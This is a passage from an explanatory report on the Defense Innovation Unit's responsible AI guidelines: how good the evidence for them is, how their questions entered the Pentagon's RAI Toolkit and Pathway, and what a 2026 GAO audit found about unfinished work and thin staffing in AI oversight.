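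DIU acknowledged that, to its knowledge, nobody in DoD had ever audited a deployed AI system. DoD had adopted a principle calling for auditable methods almost three years earlier, and DIU asks teams in its development worksheet to prepare for third-party audits. DIU recommended technical standards for audits and training for DoD staff.

Margaret Mitchell, who had criticized the wording of the equitable principle, proposed using outside auditors with security clearances. Their clearances would let them examine secret systems, which outsiders are usually assumed to be unable to do. They would also be more independent than the auditors in DIU's recommendation, who would be DoD staff auditing systems that their own department had chosen, paid for and wanted to use.

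The main difficulty is that a company willing to admit weaknesses to DIU might write more guarded answers if it knew that an outside inspector would read them. One solution would be to keep the worksheets private and have the auditors test the deployed system themselves. They would then learn how it performs, which matters more than how well the vendor describes it. The auditors would still need records of what the system had done. They would also need funding, and DIU had found that DoD rarely provided money for monitoring.

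### How good the evidence is

DIU wrote the guidelines, ran the projects and judged the results, which is a good reason to discount its favorable claims. Dunnmon and Smith told Emerj that the work had sped up programs and helped avoid bad outcomes, but they gave no figures and didn't say which outcomes. The unfavorable findings are more believable, because DIU had little to gain from publicizing thin answers and missing budgets and audits.

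DIU also reported that vendors with a solid grasp of responsible AI tended to perform better overall, and it recommended considering a company's responsible AI strategy when choosing between bidders. But in the review, DIU doesn't explain how it measured either quality or how strong the link was. With only 11 vendors, one or two companies could create or hide a pattern. Even a strong link wouldn't show that the guidelines improved anyone's work, because a company with good engineers will probably build a better prototype and give better answers on the worksheet. DIU's staff may also have judged a company's answers more favorably because they already knew its prototype worked. If DIU rewards good answers with contracts, vendors will have a reason to hire people who write them well, which could weaken the link.

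Other research on such guidelines has similar limits. *RAI Guidelines* (2023) tested a set of questions, unrelated to DIU's guidelines, with 14 AI practitioners at a large technology company. The practitioners found the questions practical and said these encouraged reflection. This is more systematic evidence than a vendor's quotation in a press release, but it covers only the practitioners' opinions of the questions and doesn't show whether their systems became safer.

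The X-ray case is better evidence because it includes a specific danger and a specific response. It is still a single case, and DIU chose which projects to write about. Nobody knows whether the team would have found the problem anyway, perhaps in the clinical studies Enlitic had already planned.

To test whether the worksheets help, DIU could give them to half of its new projects, let the others work as usual, and ask outside experts to count the serious problems each team found before deployment. This would be difficult with 11 projects on subjects as different as medical scans and underwater vehicles. A simpler test would be to have every team list the risks it sees before receiving the worksheets and again after completing them. The additions to the second list would give a rough idea of what the worksheets contributed.

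## How the questions passed into department-wide guidance

In June 2022, seven months after DIU released its guidelines, DoD issued the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan to put the five principles into effect across the department. The plan contains 64 tasks, which DoD calls lines of effort, under six headings that include governance, acquisition and workforce. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which replaced the JAIC that year, coordinates the tasks. The military services and defense agencies carry out many of them and have to find their own staff for the work.

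### DIU's part in the Pathway

DIU represented the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering on the Responsible AI Working Council, which puts the Pathway into practice under the CDAO's leadership. In its 2022 review, DIU wrote that it was using the seat to develop standard documents, keep talking to industry and set up ways of reporting and managing problems. It had just gained experience in all of this with 11 vendors. The seat gave DIU a chance to pass that experience on, but is not evidence that it did so.

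Carol Smith is a more direct link. Her 2022 slides listed the Software Engineering Institute's work on DIU's report, worksheets and workshops, and noted that the institute was now also supporting the CDAO. In August 2023 she began leading a CDAO project to write templates for harms modeling. According to the institute's *Impact Assessment / Harms Analysis Templates* (2023), her team would study how different parts of DoD use AI, draft templates for selected uses, test them with development teams in spring 2024 and deliver final versions by October.

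The slides list physical injury, discrimination, loss of privacy, and financial, psychological, social and environmental harm. A team with this list is less likely to think only of accidents. The pizza-drone team, for example, might have thought of the apartment residents if it had asked whether the service was fair to every customer.

Smith's team also assumed that different kinds of systems need different impact assessments, which departs from the single repeatable process Dunnmon had wanted. But the team excluded very high-risk uses of AI from those assessments, so weapons teams may have gained little from the project. DIU was not the only influence, as the slides also mention Microsoft's own harms modeling method, a Canadian government assessment and a card game called "What Could Go Wrong?"

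### The same questions in the Toolkit

The CDAO's RAI Toolkit is a web application with questions for every stage of an AI project and a list of tools that help teams answer them. An early version was online by February 2024, when Johnson and Hanna presented it in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (2024). Matthew Johnson was then DoD's acting chief of responsible AI. The slides list DIU's guidelines and worksheets among the material the Toolkit incorporates, along with a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and an engineering standard, IEEE 7000. *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit* (Brooks), a presentation by the CDAO's lead scientist for these tools, gives DIU the same credit.

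The wording confirms the connection between DIU's questions and the department-wide guidance. In the table below, the DIU column is based on DIU's review and on accounts of the guidelines by VentureBeat and DeepLearning.AI. The other column is based on the questions for systems in use in the Department of Defense's *RAI Toolkit* and on the accompanying questionnaire about responsibilities.

| Subject | DIU guidelines | RAI Toolkit |
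|---|---|---|
| Task | Keep assessing whether the system operates as planned | "Ensure the task specification remains valid" |
| New data | "Confirm that new data doesn't degrade system performance" | "Ensure new data doesn't degrade the system" |
| Manipulation | Explain how the vendor will prevent manipulation of data | Have a plan against "intentional or unintentional manipulation of data or model outputs" and someone responsible for it |
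| Audits | Prepare for third-party audits | Assign roles for government or third-party audits |

The two sentences about new data are almost identical, and the CDAO has named its source, so it almost certainly borrowed from DIU. The other similarities are weaker evidence on their own, because any careful engineer might ask whether a system still does its job or who will audit it.

### What the CDAO added

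DIU's worksheets leave the team to track the problems it finds. The CDAO introduced "statements of concern," short summaries of the risks and opportunities from harms modeling. A team keeps a list of these statements for the life of the project. For each concern, the team decides how to measure the problem, tries to reduce it, evaluates the result, records what was done and keeps checking once the system is in use.

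One statement for the pizza drones might be "customers in apartment blocks get no deliveries." The team could measure how many orders fail at those addresses, keep a driver for those addresses, and check the number of failed orders every month. The team could easily forget the same statement if it were on a planning worksheet.

The CDAO also labeled each item with the roles involved: who does the work, who gives final approval, and who helps, advises or needs to hear the result. The responsibilities questionnaire is stricter still about changes to a system, and naming only "the engineering team" would be even less adequate there than on DIU's form. The person who certifies changes should have the authority to correct mistakes, full access to the system's inputs and outputs, and a procedure for handing over the work.

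The list of tools had more than 70 entries in 2024. Some could help with the drones' trouble with snow. For example, "out-of-distribution detection" software flags inputs that differ from a model's training data, so a drone that sees white ground for the first time could turn back or alert the operator. The CDAO explained in its guide to the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* that most of the tools were open source and that listing them was not an endorsement. Staff still need the usual approval before installing one.

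Some of the Toolkit's questions are "gates," which a team should address before moving to the next stage. A shorter edition, Toolkit LITE, concentrates on these. The CDAO lets projects define many of the thresholds, so the gates only partly supply the pass mark that DIU's worksheets lack. The section on retiring a system comes closer to a real limit, because teams should decide in advance which conditions will automatically end the system's use. The drone team could write its limit of one injury there.

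The Toolkit is voluntary and has no legal authority. In that respect it is weaker than DIU's worksheets, which a contract may require a company to complete.

Weapons are a partial exception. DoD's updated policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, now requires the projects it covers to show that they have plans for staying consistent with the five principles and the Pathway. The CDAO suggests using the Toolkit to do so. An approved weapon also needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, targets or operating environment take it outside the earlier approval, so these projects need to keep track of such changes.

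In December 2024, the CDAO released a version of the Toolkit for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. DIU wrote its worksheets before ChatGPT existed, and they work best for a system with one clear task. A chatbot that staff use for everything from emails to maintenance reports has no single task or baseline. A team could set a baseline for each use, but it would also have to find out how staff were using the chatbot. The general Toolkit already includes a question about monitoring for unintended and novel uses.

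### DIU's requests to DoD

In its 2022 review, DIU made four requests that individual projects could not meet alone. The CDAO has made some progress on them but doesn't appear to have fully met any.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office wrote a guide for quickly screening projects, in which teams weigh how likely a problem is against how serious it would be. The guide leads into the full assessment in the Responsible AI Toolkit, so it saves low-risk projects little work. Toolkit LITE is quicker, but someone still has to decide which projects can safely use it.

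Vendors had also been unsure which outside standards DoD would accept, since NIST, IEEE, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and others had all published them. The CDAO aligned its risk guide with NIST's framework, which gives companies a good idea of its preference. But a company that already follows an ISO standard can't tell from this whether it can skip the matching DoD questions.

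DIU had hoped that a central office would host and pay for monitoring tools that projects could use at little or no cost. The Toolkit helps teams find tools but does not fund them. In 2024 the CDAO was still developing a dashboard to track risks across many programs, which could have helped with Roff's worry about the combined effect of small purchases. Meanwhile, DIU was working with the Navy to buy monitoring tools for a software service shared across the Navy.

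The last request was for training in auditing AI systems. Brooks listed plans to include the Toolkit in AI courses, but learning to complete an assessment is different from learning to audit somebody else's deployed system. It is unclear whether DoD has since trained any auditors or audited a deployed system.

### Other agencies and allies

Goodman said that DIU had given its guidelines to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the Department of Transportation and had discussed them with three other agencies. It is unclear whether any of the five completed a worksheet, required one in a contract or acknowledged the guidelines as the CDAO did. Any of these would be better evidence of use than receiving or discussing the guidelines.

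The CDAO worked more with allies, though it offered them the Toolkit rather than DIU's original forms. Johnson and Hanna reported that a NATO version existed by February 2024, and Brooks described it as jointly developed. The CDAO was also working on collaborations with South Korea and US intelligence agencies.

It hoped that shared questions would help allies trust each other's systems. Suppose a Dutch system warns an American ship about an approaching drone. The ship's crew has no time to study the Dutch software, but the two navies could have compared their systems' test results and known weaknesses beforehand. Neither presentation gives an example of a NATO project that used the questions this way.

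### The January 2026 strategy

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described DoD's latest AI strategy in its October 14, 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*. Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the strategy in January. It calls for an "AI first" military on a wartime footing, with new development timelines and measures of how AI affects military missions.

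The strategy kept the term "responsible AI" but added the condition that DoD use models free from "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." These constraints are a company's rules about what customers may do with its model, which could, for example, forbid surveillance that the law allows.

This doesn't rule out DIU's questions. A team can still measure a baseline, test new data and list possible harms while working quickly. But the remedy for a harm is sometimes to limit a system's use. A vendor that finds its model often misidentifies civilians at night may want to forbid the model's use after dark. DoD could accept this as a technical limit or reject it as a restriction on lawful use, and a vendor that expects rejection may be less willing to raise the problem.

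Hegseth also directed the CDAO to ensure that existing AI policy guidance agreed with the strategy, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Voluntary guidance such as the Toolkit would be easy to change.

### GAO's findings

GAO found that much of the 2022 plan was unfinished. CDAO records from April 2026 showed 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort as incomplete, almost four years after DoD issued the plan. The Working Council, on which DIU had sat, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said they had been busy with other work, including the generative AI toolkit.

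Officials from four parts of DoD told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble getting examples of good practice from others while it set up its own oversight, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of the audit by the news site Bot Mutiny. The council has resumed its meetings but has no charter that sets out its duties or how often it should meet.

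Staffing was worse. Oliverio (2026) also reported, in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. DoD had by then counted 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each member of the division, and officials thought the true total was probably higher. The division doesn't have to review every project itself, but DIU's experts had found it demanding to work with even 11 vendors.

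GAO also surveyed ten parts of DoD about one AI use each. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. But four respondents reported that no requirements for their system matched DoD's responsible AI tenets, which are the six headings of the Pathway. Four had not identified operational risks, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. DIU's three worksheets cover these basic matters, so a team that had completed them all should have been able to answer.

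An Air Force respondent complained that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. DIU's 2022 trial had run into a similar problem. The Marine Corps couldn't get responsible AI tools on its classified systems, although the CDAO had planned versions for such systems in 2024.

GAO cautioned that ten uses are too few to represent the whole department. It also ran the survey between June and August 2025, so the answers can't show what the January 2026 strategy changed.

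GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs, and DoD agreed to both by email. The agreement may not change much soon, because CDAO officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff while the division was being restructured. EconoTimes reported that both recommendations were still open and had no completion date.

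GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out earlier GAO recommendations as well. In one, GAO had asked for a timeline for defining and identifying DoD's AI workforce. DoD planned to assign job codes by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish.

### Whether DIU still uses the guidelines

Until August 2025 the CDAO reported to the deputy secretary. DoD then placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whom DIU had represented on the council. In November 2026 DoD renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence."

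The office's website moved from AI.mil to SI.mil and lost most of its information about staff and structure. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the site's leadership page listed only two officials. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, promised that existing programs and partnerships would continue. It is unclear who now runs the responsible AI work.

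It is also unclear whether DIU still publishes the worksheets for its own guidelines or requires them in new agreements, although it wrote in 2022 that it intended to continue and expand the work. DIU could stop using the worksheets without repealing anything. If it left them out of its next agreement, people outside the project might never know.
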